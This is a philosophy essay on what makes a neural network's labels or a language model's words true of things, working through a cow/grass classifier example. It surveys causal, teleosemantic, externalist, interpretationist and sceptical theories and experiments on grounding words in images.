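Fodor's other objections to the learning period are weaker here. He argued that learning has no principled stopping point, but engineers usually stop updating a network at a definite time, although they may retrain it later. He also argued that the account doesn't allow innate symbols to be false, but a classifier's label is learned.

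Another way to allow for error is to say that a symbol means only what causes it in normal conditions. A voltmeter with corroded terminals may read zero, and we take this to mean "no voltage", not "no voltage or corroded terminals". Fodor replied that we know this only because we know what a voltmeter is for, and that what an artefact is for depends on what people intend. A classifier is also an artefact, so if the first team built theirs to find cows, it gave the wrong answer for both the beach and the meadow.

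### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own theory tries to do without anyone's intentions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal theories sets it out, a symbol "X" means X if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that Xs cause "X"s.
2. If anything else causes "X"s, it does so only because Xs do, and Xs don't depend on it in the same way.
3. This dependence holds at a single time, and is not a matter of which link came first.

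For example, a fox in poor light may make someone think "dog", but only because dogs make them think "dog". If dogs stopped having this effect, foxes would stop too. But the person could learn to recognise foxes and still think "dog" when they see dogs. The thought therefore means *dog*, and it is false when a fox causes it.

The theory seems to imply that "cow" means grass in our classifier, because the network's response to cows in fields depends on its response to grass, and not the reverse. If the network stopped responding to grass, pictures of cows in fields would no longer trigger the label, but meadows would still trigger it if cows disappeared.

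The third condition rules out one possible defence of the ordinary verdict, that grass triggers the label only because engineers once trained the network on cows. The condition is reasonable, since Pavlov's dogs salivated at a bell only because they had previously salivated at food, but salivating at the bell was not a false thought about food.

Fodor's theory may not even imply that "cow" means grass. A meadow affects the classifier only through the pixels of a picture. If grass always triggered the label through the same pattern of pixels, the response to grass would depend on the response to that pattern, and "cow" would mean the pattern. If many patterns can trigger the label, the network could lose its response to any one of them and keep the rest. There might then be no single link on which all the others depend, and the label would have no meaning by Fodor's conditions.

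Direct interference is also a problem, because electrodes could presumably trigger the brain state for *dog* whether or not dogs do, which violates the second condition. Engineers can interfere with a network more easily, by changing its internal values until it outputs "cow".

Critics also ask why the effects of foxes should depend on the effects of dogs. The obvious answer, that people mistake foxes for dogs, assumes that they already have a thought that means *dog*, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

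In 1999 the philosopher Robert Rupert proposed a theory that relies on actual encounters and so avoids many of these hypothetical cases. It covers only mental terms for natural kinds, such as animal species. On his theory, a term means the kind whose members trigger it in the highest proportion of encounters. If a term occurs in four of six encounters with one kind and in all three encounters with another, it means the second, even though the first has triggered it more often.

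This account can give odd results for a classifier. Suppose ours has processed pictures of 100 cows, 90 of them on grass, and 20 horses, all on grass. It labelled 90% of the cows and 100% of the horses "cow". If cows and horses are the only candidates, the account implies that the label "cow" means horse, because the classifier applied it to a higher percentage of the horses.

### What did training select the network to do?

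Teleosemantic theories hold that what a state represents depends on its function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains that, on most versions, a thing's function is what a process of selection favoured it for. A damaged heart that can't pump blood still has the function of pumping it, because hearts exist today as a result of pumping blood in the past. A representation can similarly fail to perform its function, so these theories allow for a representation to be wrong.

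A standard example is the frog, which snaps at small, dark, moving things. On Ruth Millikan's theory, the frog's visual signal means that frog food is present, because the mechanism that uses the signal fed the frog's ancestors only when the signal coincided with food. On Karen Neander's theory, the signal's meaning depends on what the visual system can respond to. The system can't detect nutrition, so selection can't have favoured it for doing so, and the signal means that something small, dark and moving is present. A frog that snaps at a moving pellet is making a mistake on Millikan's theory but not on Neander's.

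Paul Pietroski's example against Millikan is even closer to our classifier. He imagined creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things trigger and that they enjoy, so they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. This keeps them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and natural selection favours the mutation for that reason alone. Millikan accepts that on her theory the state means "no snorf this way". Pietroski objects that kimu would run to a red flag in a crowd of snorf, and that they may never have met a snorf and may be unable to recognise one. On his view, and on Neander's theory, the state means red.

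Our classifier responds to grass as the kimu respond to red. It succeeded in training because the pictures contained cows, just as the kimu survived because there were no snorf on the hill. If Millikan's approach applies here, "cow" means cow and both answers are mistakes. If Neander's applies, "cow" means grass and both answers are correct, because training can't have selected the network for a sensitivity to cows that it never had.

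All this assumes that gradient descent is a kind of selection. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) argues that it is, and that it selects weights. The changes to the weights are not random, because the gradient determines their direction, but the paper argues that this doesn't rule out selection, since breeders also control the variation in selective breeding. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) applies the idea of selection to meaning. It treats the training of language models as a form of artificial selection, in which a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the loss.

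Training is only partly like breeding. A breeder starts with many animals and lets only some reproduce. Ordinary gradient descent has a single set of weights, with no rivals, and calculates how a small change would affect the loss before making it. But teleosemantics doesn't always require rivals that reproduce. David Papineau and Fred Dretske both allow learning to create functions, and Justin Garson would say the same of some processes in which things persist at different rates without being copied. The network has its present weights largely because of how they affect its outputs. Gradient descent therefore seems similar enough to learning for these theories to apply.

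It is harder to say what gradient descent selects for. If the labellers mistook some life-size plastic cows for real ones, the network reduced its loss as much by answering "cow" for those pictures as for pictures of real cows. So the network's function might be to predict what labellers would write, and "cow" might mean "a labeller would call this a cow".

Biologists' examples raise a similar problem but allow a better answer. Imagine rabbits with neurons that fire at dogs and make the rabbits freeze. The neurons also fire at things that look like dogs, so natural selection could have favoured them for responding to dogs or for responding to anything that looks like one. Millikan and Neander reply that only real dogs eat rabbits, so only dogs explain why the neurons helped. Nothing in our classifier's training corresponds to being eaten. Cows could matter more after training. For example,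 if a farmer kept the classifier only as long as its counts matched the number of cows at milking time, the cows themselves would help explain why it was still in use.

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises another objection to which the farmer's use of the output is relevant. It argues that teleosemantics explains the content of states in a system already organised to use them, but can't explain how such a system first arises. During training, only the loss calculation uses the classifier's output. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) likewise concludes that a state's content depends on both what produces it and what the system is set up to do with it.

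Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment poses a well-known problem for theories based on history. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact physical duplicate of a person. Swampman behaves just like the original, but he has no history of selection, so on these theories his states represent nothing. Similarly, if a random number generator happened to produce our classifier's weights, the resulting network would give the same answers as the trained one, but on these theories its label "cow" would not be true or false of anything.

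According to *The Concept of Representation in ML*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts that Swampman would not have settled representational content at first. Shea also allows functions to come from design. If a farmer installed the accidental network to find cows, it would have a function, and its answer for the meadow could be wrong. This view seems sensible, but it again relies on what somebody wants the network for.

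### The same kind as the samples

Kripke and Putnam thought that people can introduce a word using samples, and that the nature of the samples then settles what else the word is true of. In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke imagined introducing "gold" as the name of the substance that certain items, or almost all of them, are made of. The word would then be true of gold that looks nothing like the samples, and false of fool's gold that looks just like them. The words "almost all" allow for a few mistakes among the samples, such as the plastic cows.

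Putnam's claim that "water" was never true of a perfect lookalike comes from his Twin Earth thought experiment. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that its rivers and lakes contain a liquid with a different chemical formula, which he abbreviated to XYZ. In 1750, before anyone could tell the two liquids apart, a speaker on Earth and their double on Twin Earth might have had all the same experiences and dispositions. Putnam nevertheless held that "water" was true of H2O when the Earth speaker used it and of XYZ when the double did, because their samples were of different substances.

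On this approach, our classifier's label "cow" is true of anything of the same kind as the animals in the training pictures. The animal on the beach is of that kind, and the meadow contains no such animal, so both answers are mistakes. The network's inability to recognise a cow on a beach doesn't change what "cow" is true of, just as "water" wasn't true of XYZ in 1750 even though people then couldn't have told XYZ from water.

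Theories that also require a symbol to respond reliably to what it means give a different result. According to *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, Dretske thought that someone who learned "water" only from XYZ, on a planet that had both liquids, would mean "H2O or XYZ", because either would have triggered the concept. Artiga (2012) describes Jesse Prinz's compromise, on which a concept means only what both originally caused it and reliably triggers it. This excludes XYZ from what people on Earth mean by "water". But it doesn't make our classifier's label mean "cow", because the training pictures contained both cows and grass, and only grass reliably triggers the label.

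Even without that requirement, each sample belongs to more than one kind. The philosophers Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny discuss this as the "qua problem", from the Latin for "as". Someone who names a species by pointing at a tiger is also pointing at a mammal and an animal, so something must make the name apply to the tiger as a member of its species. A picture of a Friesian in a field is a sample of a breed, of cattle, of mammals and of grass. The team that wanted to find pasture used the same files as the team that wanted to find cattle, so the files alone can't make one team's label true of pasture and the other's true of cattle. Kotarbińska's definition by samples left the same gap because it did not specify in what respect things had to be alike.

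A sensible reply is that whoever introduces a word also has some idea of the sort of thing they are naming, such as a kind of animal. That idea rules out grass, though it doesn't by itself choose between cattle and mammals. But the classifier didn't have the idea before training, so it must come from the engineers. People also sometimes use one word for more than one underlying substance. "Jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which people once couldn't tell apart.

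*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) adapts Kripke's approach to AI systems by removing assumptions that apply only to humans. It also borrows from teleosemantics to explain how a system's state could attribute a property to something. This approach might give an output a meaning that doesn't depend on how readers interpret it. It would still need to explain why the samples count as samples of cows rather than grass, and the example of our two teams shows that the pictures alone can't settle this.

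### Deferring to the trainers' language

If the engineers have to supply the relevant kind, perhaps their language fixes the meaning of the label. The philosopher Tyler Burge argued in 1979 that what one person means often depends on other people's language in this way. In one of his examples, a patient who has arthritis in several joints tells a doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and the patient accepts the correction. Burge held that the patient had a false belief about arthritis, rather than a true belief about some broader condition that he privately called "arthritis".

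Burge then imagined the same patient, with the same physical history, in a community where doctors also use "arthritis" for the condition in his thigh. There, the patient's belief would be true. So whether someone is right can depend on how other people use a word, even when nothing inside that person differs.

Like Burge's patients, our two teams' networks are identical, but one gives a false answer and the other a true one. The first network's label is the English word "cow", and the labellers who supplied it would not call an empty meadow a cow. The second network's label is "pasture", which is true of the meadow.

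One weakness of the analogy is that the patient defers to the doctor, while the network doesn't defer to anyone. The patient wants to use "arthritis" as others do, and gives up his claim when he learns he was wrong. The network produces a number that another program prints as "cow". The engineers may retrain it if they don't like the result, but retraining isn't the same as the network accepting that it misused a word.

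Deference therefore gives a good account of the printed word, whatever we think about the network's internal states. A farmer who reads "cow" and finds an empty meadow has read something false. But deference doesn't fully explain what makes a word true of new cases, because it relies on what the labellers' own word "cow" is true of. The labellers may not agree on this, since some people call any cattle cows while others exclude bulls.

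### Charity and triangulation

Davidson thought we should ask how someone would interpret the speaker. An interpreter who doesn't know the speaker's language has to work out the speaker's meaning and beliefs at the same time. Davidson argued that this is possible only if the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right and fairly consistent, which he called the principle of charity.

Suppose the interpreter has 1,000 pictures: 470 of cows on grass, 30 of cows on beaches, 20 of empty meadows and 480 with neither cows nor grass. Our classifier is wrong about 50 of them if "cow" means cow and about none if it means grass, so the principle of charity seems to favour reading "cow" as grass.

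But Davidson applied charity to everything a speaker says and does, and some mistakes are easier to understand than others. Suppose a person calls an empty meadow "cow" but also says that cows give milk, have four legs and eat grass. An interpreter would do better to conclude that the person means cow and has misidentified something in the meadow. The classifier produces only labels for pictures, so the interpreter has no such statements to weigh against them.

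Davidson later put more emphasis on triangulation. The causes of any response form a chain. When someone says "cow", the chain includes the cow, the light it reflects and the pattern on the speaker's retina. Davidson thought that we can single out the cow only because a second person also responds to it, so that the two people's chains meet at the cow, and because the two respond to each other's responses.

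Cows and grass appear together in the training pictures, so those pictures alone don't show whether an engineer and the network are responding to cows or to grass. The engineer calls a cow on a beach a cow, but the network doesn't. Two people who disagreed this way could each notice the disagreement and try to find out what the other was responding to. The engineer can notice it and retrain the network, but the network does not respond to the engineer as someone with a view about the same animal.

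Davidson also held that nobody can have beliefs without understanding that a belief can be false. By that standard, the classifier has made no judgement about the beach or the meadow, so it has neither made a mistake nor correctly applied another concept. Critics object that this standard denies beliefs to animals and young infants.

### The possibility that no fact decides

None of these theories has won general agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal theories, no approach is commonly agreed to separate the causes that fix meaning from other causes without relying on existing meanings. In the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, three philosophers connected with Fodor's former department at Rutgers University told the writer it was accepted wisdom there that nobody had properly solved the disjunction problem. The writer disagreed with their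 overall verdict and thought Dretske, Millikan, Fodor and others had made important progress.

A sceptic goes further and claims that no fact makes the label true or false of a new case. If Kripke's argument about "quus" succeeds, there are facts about how the classifier responds to the beach and the meadow, but none about whether "cow" is true of them. Engineers could still count the outputs they don't want and try to reduce them.

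The failure of the theories so far is only weak evidence for scepticism, since a correct theory may be hard to find. Scepticism is also hard to limit to machines. If nothing makes a word true of new cases, nothing makes the engineers' word "cow" true of the animal on the beach, and their complaint that the classifier missed a cow is no more true than the classifier's output.

If there is a fact of the matter, our verdict on the classifier depends on whether we look for that fact inside the network. Theories that rely on what the network responds to mostly imply that our classifier correctly applied the concept *grass*. To say that it made mistakes about cows, we have to appeal to why it succeeded in training, the animals in the pictures, or the people who made and use it.

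| Theory | What fixes whether the label is true | Verdict on the two answers | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude causal theory | Whatever triggers the label | Both correct | No use of the label could be a mistake |
| Dretske's learning period | The property that the network learned to respond to | Both correct, by his test for concepts | Whatever triggers the label later would also have triggered it in training |
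| Fodor's asymmetric dependence | The cause on which all the other causes depend | Both correct, if the label means anything | The dependence seems to need meaning to explain it |
| Millikan's teleosemantics | The condition that explains past success | Both mistakes | The loss rewards matching the labellers, even when they are wrong |
| Neander's teleosemantics | What selection favoured the system for responding to | Both correct | It may leave too little room for error |
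| Function by design | What people built or installed the network to detect | Both mistakes | It relies on people's intentions |
| Kripke and Putnam on samples | Being of the same kind as the samples | Both mistakes, if the kind is cattle | The samples belong to many kinds |
| Burge's deference | The language of the people who supplied the label | Both mistakes | The network doesn't defer to anyone |
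| Davidson's interpretation | The best overall interpretation of the speaker | Neither, because the network makes no judgements | It denies beliefs to animals and infants |
| Scepticism | Nothing | Neither | It applies equally to human words |

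## Do language models learn what words refer to, or only which words can replace which?

The classifier in the previous section was trained on pictures of cows, but a language model trained only on text encounters the word "cow" only among other words, and is trained to predict which word comes next. So it might learn only substitution patterns, meaning regularities in which expressions can replace which in a text. Whether a model could learn what "cow" refers to from such patterns depends partly on what "replace" means, and linguists and philosophers have used the idea of substitution in at least three ways.

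### Contexts, truth and inference

The linguist Zellig Harris classified expressions by the contexts in which they occur. "Hot" and "cold" are very alike by this standard, since both fit "The soup is ___", "a ___ drink" and "It was a ___ day". Language models represent each word as a vector, or list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors.

Under Leibniz's stricter test, two expressions are equivalent only if replacing one with the other never changes whether a sentence is true. Gottlob Frege's standard example is "the Morning Star" and "the Evening Star", which both refer to Venus. If the Morning Star is a planet, so is the Evening Star. Frege noticed that the replacement can fail in reports of belief, because someone may believe that the Morning Star is a planet without believing that the Evening Star is one.

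"Hot" and "cold" pass Harris's test but fail Leibniz's in the same sentences. Suppose a text consists of four sentences: "The soup is hot", "The soup is cold", "I want a hot drink" and "I want a cold drink". The two words have exactly the same contexts, so a learner couldn't tell from the text how they differ, even though they are not true of the same bowls of soup.

Brandom distinguishes names from predicates by the inferences we can make when we replace one expression with another, as Arai and Tsugawa (2024) explain in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*. Replacing "the Morning Star" with "the Evening Star" gives a good inference, and so does the reverse. Predicates can allow an inference in only one direction. "The soup is scalding" implies "The soup is hot", but not the other way round. Neither "hot" nor "cold" implies the other, and anyone who says the soup is hot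 has ruled out its being cold.

A larger text would separate "hot" from "cold". It might contain "so hot that it burned my tongue" and "so cold that the pond froze", and a model that learned enough such patterns could perhaps draw the inferences Brandom cares about. (Arai and Tsugawa concede that language models do not sort words into names and predicates by testing such inferences.) But "burned" and "froze" are words too, and if someone reinterpreted all the related words together, the patterns might stay the same.

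### Putnam's permutation argument

Hilary Putnam argued in 1981 that even the truth values of all our sentences would not settle what our words refer to. His argument works in a world of three objects, Venus, Earth and Neptune, and a language with three names and three predicates. The table gives the usual interpretation of these words and a permuted one, which replaces Venus with Earth, Earth with Neptune, and Neptune with Venus in the reference of every name and predicate.

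| Expression | Usual interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Venus" | Venus | Earth |
| "Earth" | Earth | Neptune |
| "Neptune" | Neptune | Venus |
| "is hot" | true of Venus | true of Earth |
| "is cold" | true of Neptune | true of Venus |
| "is closer to the Sun than" | true of Venus and Earth, Venus and Neptune, Earth and Neptune | true of Earth and Neptune, Earth and Venus, Neptune and Venus |

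"Venus is hot" is true on both the usual interpretation and the permuted one, where "Venus" refers to Earth and "is hot" is true of Earth. "Earth is hot" is false on both. On the permuted interpretation, "Earth" refers to Neptune, so "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" is about Earth and Neptune, in that order, and the permuted predicate is true of that pair.

The same holds for every sentence in the language. A simple sentence is true on the usual interpretation if the named object is in the predicate's extension. On the interpretation permuted by π, it is true if π of that object is in the set formed by applying π to every member of the extension. Since π never sends two objects to the same object, these conditions always agree. "Not", "and" and "or" depend only on the truth values of the sentences they join, and "everything" and "something" still range over the same three planets.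 Three objects have 3! = 6 permutations, so six interpretations agree on every sentence.

A text-only model has less information about what words refer to than Putnam allowed, because its training text includes falsehoods and doesn't reliably mark them. Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, argues that even mechanical symbol manipulation involves "minimal semantic contents", since a system must at least identify a symbol and its position among others. That may be so, but these contents can't determine which of the six interpretations is correct, because all six agree on which word is "Venus" and where it occurs.

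One reply is that "Venus" refers to Venus because astronomers' use of the name traces back to that planet. Putnam answered that "traces back to" is just more language, which a permutation can reinterpret like everything else. David Lewis objected that, on a causal theory, the causal connection itself fixes reference, whatever anyone's words for it mean. Lewis seems right, but that connection lies outside the text, so it remains open whether it can fix reference for a model that gets only the text.

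### What labelled pairs rule out

Suppose an engineer adds a photograph of Venus labelled "Venus", and that, for now, we assume the photograph settles which planet the label refers to. Two of the six interpretations remain, the usual one and one that swaps Earth and Neptune. A labelled photograph of Earth rules out the swap. In general, if each of n objects has its own name and the engineer labels k of them, (n − k)! interpretations remain. With 1,000 objects and 900 labels, that is 100!, or about 9.3 × 10¹⁵⁷.

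Some predicates exclude more permutations than others. The label "hot" on the photograph of Venus excludes as many as the name did, because Venus is the only hot object in this world. The label "planet" excludes none, even if the engineer puts it on photographs of all three.

Labels leave several things open, however many there are. A photograph of Venus also shows one side of Venus and a brief stage in its history, so Quine's question about which of these the word refers to still applies. Labels for these three planets also don't determine whether "hot" applies to a fourth. And the model receives only the pixels of a photograph, so a labelled pair connects a word to a picture rather than to a planet. Someone could claim that the picture taken of Venus represents Earth, the picture of Earth represents Neptune, and the picture of Neptune represents Venus. Every label would stay on the same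 picture, but the planets the words refer to would be permuted again. We reject this claim because we know where the camera was pointing, but the model's training need not include that fact.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish sensorimotor grounding, which connects a word's representation to perceptual or motor representations, from referential grounding, which connects a representation to something in the world. They imagine an implant that records everything its wearer perceives and does, and a model that learns from millions of lifetimes of recordings to predict the next few seconds. That model would connect "apple" with the look, taste and weight of apples. But like a language model, it would learn only from records of people's dealings with apples. If it could still refer to apples, a lack of pictures can't be what stops a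 language model from doing so. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the recordings would carry far more information about the world than text does.

### Matching words and pictures without labels

Putnam's argument depends on reinterpreting the predicates along with the names. If "is closer to the Sun than" must keep applying to the same pairs of objects, only the usual interpretation of the names makes all the right sentences about distance true. Fixing which objects a relation applies to can therefore help determine what names refer to, as labels do.

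In *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems* (2019), the psychologists Roads and Love investigated whether the relations among words resemble those among pictures closely enough to help work out what words refer to. They took word vectors that an algorithm had computed from how often words occur near each other in 840 billion tokens of web text. Then they ran the same algorithm on how often two kinds of object appear together in about 9 million images. This gave them two sets of similarities between concepts, one from text and one from images.

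A mapping pairs each word with one image concept. Suppose that in both systems cats and dogs are the most similar pair, dogs and violins come next, and cats and violins are the least similar. If the mapping is correct, the two rankings match and their rank correlation is 1. If it pairs the word "cat" with the image concept of dogs and "dog" with the image concept of cats, the correlation drops to 0.5. A learner could in principle look for the mapping with the highest correlation without receiving any picture together with its name.

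There are n! possible mappings for n concepts, or 3,628,800 for 10 concepts, and only one is correct. Roads and Love sampled up to 10,000 mappings at each level of accuracy and checked whether the more accurate ones also made the similarities agree better. The correlation between accuracy and agreement was only 0.16 with 10 concepts, but 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300. Adding concepts made the correct mapping easier to recognise, even though it vastly increased the number of wrong ones.

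The wrong mappings with high agreement tended to confuse similar concepts. Swapping two concepts within the same group, such as two fruits, lowered the agreement by an average of 0.16%, while swapping concepts from different groups lowered it by 1.31%. Some wrong mappings had higher agreement than the correct one, especially when there were few concepts. Adding sounds as a third system helped in these cases, and so did choosing words that children learn early.

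The experiment is good evidence that text preserves much of the structure of what people write about. But most of the analysis used image concepts taken from annotations, so people or machines had already sorted the images into named classes. Only the matching of the two systems used no labels. Roads and Love also report relatively good results with vectors computed from pixels. They knew the correct mapping in advance and did not show how a learner could find it among all the others.

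Even a perfect match would connect words with image concepts, and the question about the camera would then apply to the images. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that structural matches alone cannot make a system refer, because it is trivial to find some mapping that preserves structure between two sets of things. Roads and Love avoid this problem by choosing the relevant similarities beforehand, but a theory of reference would have to explain why those similarities are the relevant ones.

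A language model that has learned from text how words are related may need only a few examples to connect those words to a particular world. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a 2022 experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who built small grid worlds out of text characters and described positions in them with words such as "left" and "north". Given a few examples in its prompt, the language model GPT-3 could handle direction words that the examples had left out, even when the researchers rotated the world. So GPT-3 had apparently learned from text how the directions are related, and the examples determined which way they pointed on the grid.

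### Starting a language model from pictures

Bylinina tested what labelled pictures can add to a language model that otherwise learns from text. The model was small, predicted words hidden in a sentence, and trained on about 10 million words. Such a model normally starts with a random vector for each word. Bylinina instead took 563,000 image regions that people had labelled and used an image-processing network to turn each region into a vector. The average of the vectors for regions labelled "banana" became the model's starting vector for "banana". The network had trained on images alone, so the labelled regions were the only link between words and pictures. After that, the model trained only on text.

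Bylinina trained nine models with such starting vectors, using three image networks and three vocabulary sizes, and compared them with models that started from random numbers. Most tests of grammar showed no consistent difference. Another test checked whether a model rates a true sentence about an object's properties above a false one. All nine models did better on it than the comparison models, by an average of 1.3 percentage points.

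Bylinina built a test of 7,416 items about colour, material, size and shape. One item requires the model to assign a higher probability to "A cucumber is green" than to "A dune is green". In three repeated training runs, the model with visual starting vectors scored 2.2, 2.7 and 2.9 points higher than the one with random starting vectors.

The visual vector given to "cucumber" may not be why the model did better on that word. Pairs of nouns gained about three points if both had visual vectors and about one point otherwise, but the nouns with visual vectors were also more common. When Bylinina reweighted the results so that both groups had the same mix of frequencies, the gains were 1.2 and 1.0 points. The groups also overlapped, because 76% of the nouns supposedly without visual vectors contained word pieces that had them.

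Bylinina then generated pictures for 1,155 words that had none, to get a cleaner comparison. These pictures added nothing to the earlier gain, but the test wasn't fair. About six target words shared each picture, so the new words got nearly identical vectors.

By the end of training, the words' vectors had moved almost entirely away from their starting points, but the pattern of similarities among them partly survived. That pattern had a correlation of 0.31 with the original visual pattern, compared with 0.10 in the model that started from random numbers.

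So the labelled regions had a lasting effect, but the test only measures which sentences a model assigns high probability. The finished model can't take a picture as input, so it can't apply "cucumber" to anything. The surviving similarities don't settle what the words refer to either, because they would be the same if someone swapped the words' referents. A useful further experiment would shuffle the starting vectors, so that "banana" starts with the vector for "lorry" and so on. If the shuffled model improved as much as the original, the benefit wouldn't come from pairing each word with the right pictures.

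### Can a model learn reference from text alone?

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning, which they defined as the relation between expressions and what speakers use them to communicate. They imagined two people on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, and eventually starts answering in place of one of them. Its small talk is convincing, but when the other islander, facing an angry bear and holding some sticks, asks for help, the octopus has nothing useful to say because it has never been able to connect "bear" or "stick" with anything.

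The bear example no longer holds as a prediction about performance. Current models can suggest what to do about a bear, since people have written plenty of advice on the subject. But the argument of principle doesn't depend on the example. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made a similar point in 1990 about someone who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary and finds only strings of symbols that lead to more strings.

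Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that Bender and Koller separate form from meaning too sharply. People tend to mention events in the order they happened, as in "Veni, vidi, vici", and to put words for related things near each other. The form of a text therefore carries information about the world. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that text carries no such information, and Roads and Love's results support it. But it doesn't solve Putnam's problem, because information about how things are related fits equally well however the things are permuted.

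In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that a word's meaning comes largely from its conceptual role and doesn't have to begin with reference. A word's conceptual role is how the internal state for that word relates to other internal states. They argue that we can tell whether a model has such meanings only by examining how its internal states are related, not from its training data or objective. Words such as "unicorn", which have a meaning but refer to nothing, make this view attractive.

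If Piantadosi and Hill claim only that models have this kind of meaning, the permutation argument limits their claim but doesn't contradict it. All six interpretations of the planetary language give "Venus" the same role, so the role can't determine which planet the word refers to. And if Putnam was right about Twin Earth, a word can have the same role for two speakers who refer to different things with it.

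### Inherited reference

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, look to the history of a text to explain whether its words refer. They compare two ways someone might come across the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In one, ants crawling through sand happen to trace its letters. In the other, it arrives in a message from Luke, a student who has just read it in a short article and knows nothing else about Peano. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, because it was Kurt Gödel who proved the result.

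Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano even though his only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel better and he couldn't tell the two men apart. It refers to Peano because Luke picked it up from a community whose use of it goes back to him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model's words might refer for the same reason. People used the words in its training text to refer, and the words have that history whether or not the model has access to it.

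This answers the permutation argument in the way Lewis suggested. "Venus" in a model's output refers to Venus rather than Earth because of where the word came from. But as Mandelkern and Linzen note, Bender and Koller were mainly asking whether a model can *learn* the relation between words and the world. A word can have a referent even when its user, like Luke, has learned little about it.

Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to the speech community. Membership may require drawing some of the usual inferences, such as from "elm" to "tree", which a language model should be good at. It may also require certain intentions, and this is a bigger difficulty. Luke presumably intends, at least implicitly, to use "Peano" as other people do, but it is unclear whether a model intends anything. Mandelkern and Linzen warn against asking more of models than of young children, who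 can use names without being able to explain reference.

They also imagine Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen and eventually writes messages like anyone else. It is hard to deny that Izzy's "Peano" refers to Peano, so the example shows that isolation from the world does not rule out reference. But Izzy is a person who wants to get out of the chamber and sends messages saying so. A critic can accept the example and still doubt that a language model has whatever else allows Izzy to refer.

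Inheritance also doesn't easily explain new names for new things. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2024) discuss the view that a language model is like a library or a photocopier, whose pages have meaning only because people wrote the originals. They argue that even a new sentence can inherit its meaning from the human text behind it. But suppose a model searches a company's records for the cause of a fault, finds a cause that nobody has noticed, and in its report calls it "Marlow", a name no earlier speaker has used for it.

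A defender of inheritance could reply that the report introduces the name with a description, such as "the fault that deletes Tuesday's orders", whose words all have a human history. This covers some cases, but something still has to make "Marlow" a name for what the description picks out, as an intention would in a person. Lederman and Mahowald point to interpretationism, the view that a system has the beliefs, desires and intentions that explain its behaviour well. An interpretationist could say that the model intended to name the fault, without claiming that it is conscious. As Mandelkern and Linzen report, Lederman and Mahowald don't think models belong to our speech communities. They think models' words refer because models are causally sensitive to whether their training data are intelligible.

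### Does human feedback connect a model to the world?

After pre-training, developers usually train a chatbot further on people's judgements of its answers. Raters compare two answers to the same question, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to score the preferred answer higher. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Two sides of the dispute over reference draw opposite conclusions from this procedure.

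Coelho Mollo and Millière think training on human ratings can complete the case that language models' words refer to things. In their view, a state of a system refers to something if it carries information about that thing and if learning or selection gave it the function of doing so. Text can supply the information at second hand. Most people know of enriched uranium only through testimony, but their thoughts are still about uranium, and a language model is one step further removed. Predicting the next word gives the model only a function within language. But raters are often told to prefer truthful answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. A model trained on their ratings therefore has the function of producing accurate statements, and it fails at that function when it produces a false one.

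Arai and Tsugawa argue from the same training that models do not represent the world at all. People can change the training data and the ratings as they like. If every "Apples are red" in the data became "Apples are rainbow-colored", the model would probably come to say that instead. Arai and Tsugawa conclude that truth for a chatbot is a matter of consensus between it and the people who talk to it, with bad ratings acting as sanctions. They acknowledge a mismatch with Brandom's theory, which is about separate propositions, whereas a model computes with continuous vectors.

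The apple example doesn't support so strong a conclusion. If a school taught children that apples are rainbow-coloured, the children would have a false belief about apples. A model that is easy to mislead can still refer to apples too, and calling it misled assumes that its sentence is about apples. A consensus theory also makes it hard to say what has gone wrong if the raters and the model agree on a falsehood.

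But Arai and Tsugawa's description of the training does expose a weakness in Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument. The reward model minimises this loss, averaged over many comparisons:

loss = −ln σ(r(preferred answer) − r(other answer))

Here r is the score the reward model gives to an answer, and σ is a function that turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. If the preferred answer scores 1 point more, the loss is about 0.31, and if it scores 2 points more, the loss is about 0.13. The loss depends on which answer the rater preferred, not on whether that answer is true. A rater who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia will push the scores towards "Sydney" just as effectively as a better-informed rater pushes them towards "Canberra". As with the plastic cows, training might give the model the function of producing what raters take to be true. Tasks with an independent check,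 such as running the code a model has written, largely avoid this problem, but running code connects the model to what programs do, not to cows or uranium.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument continues to draw objections. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with them that referential grounding is the relevant kind, but holds that the problem remains unsolved. Coelho Mollo and Millière later restated their view in a blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Wolfgang Stegemann, one of two readers who replied, objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. His objection doesn't apply to their argument, because they say explicitly that they aren't claiming that models understand anything.

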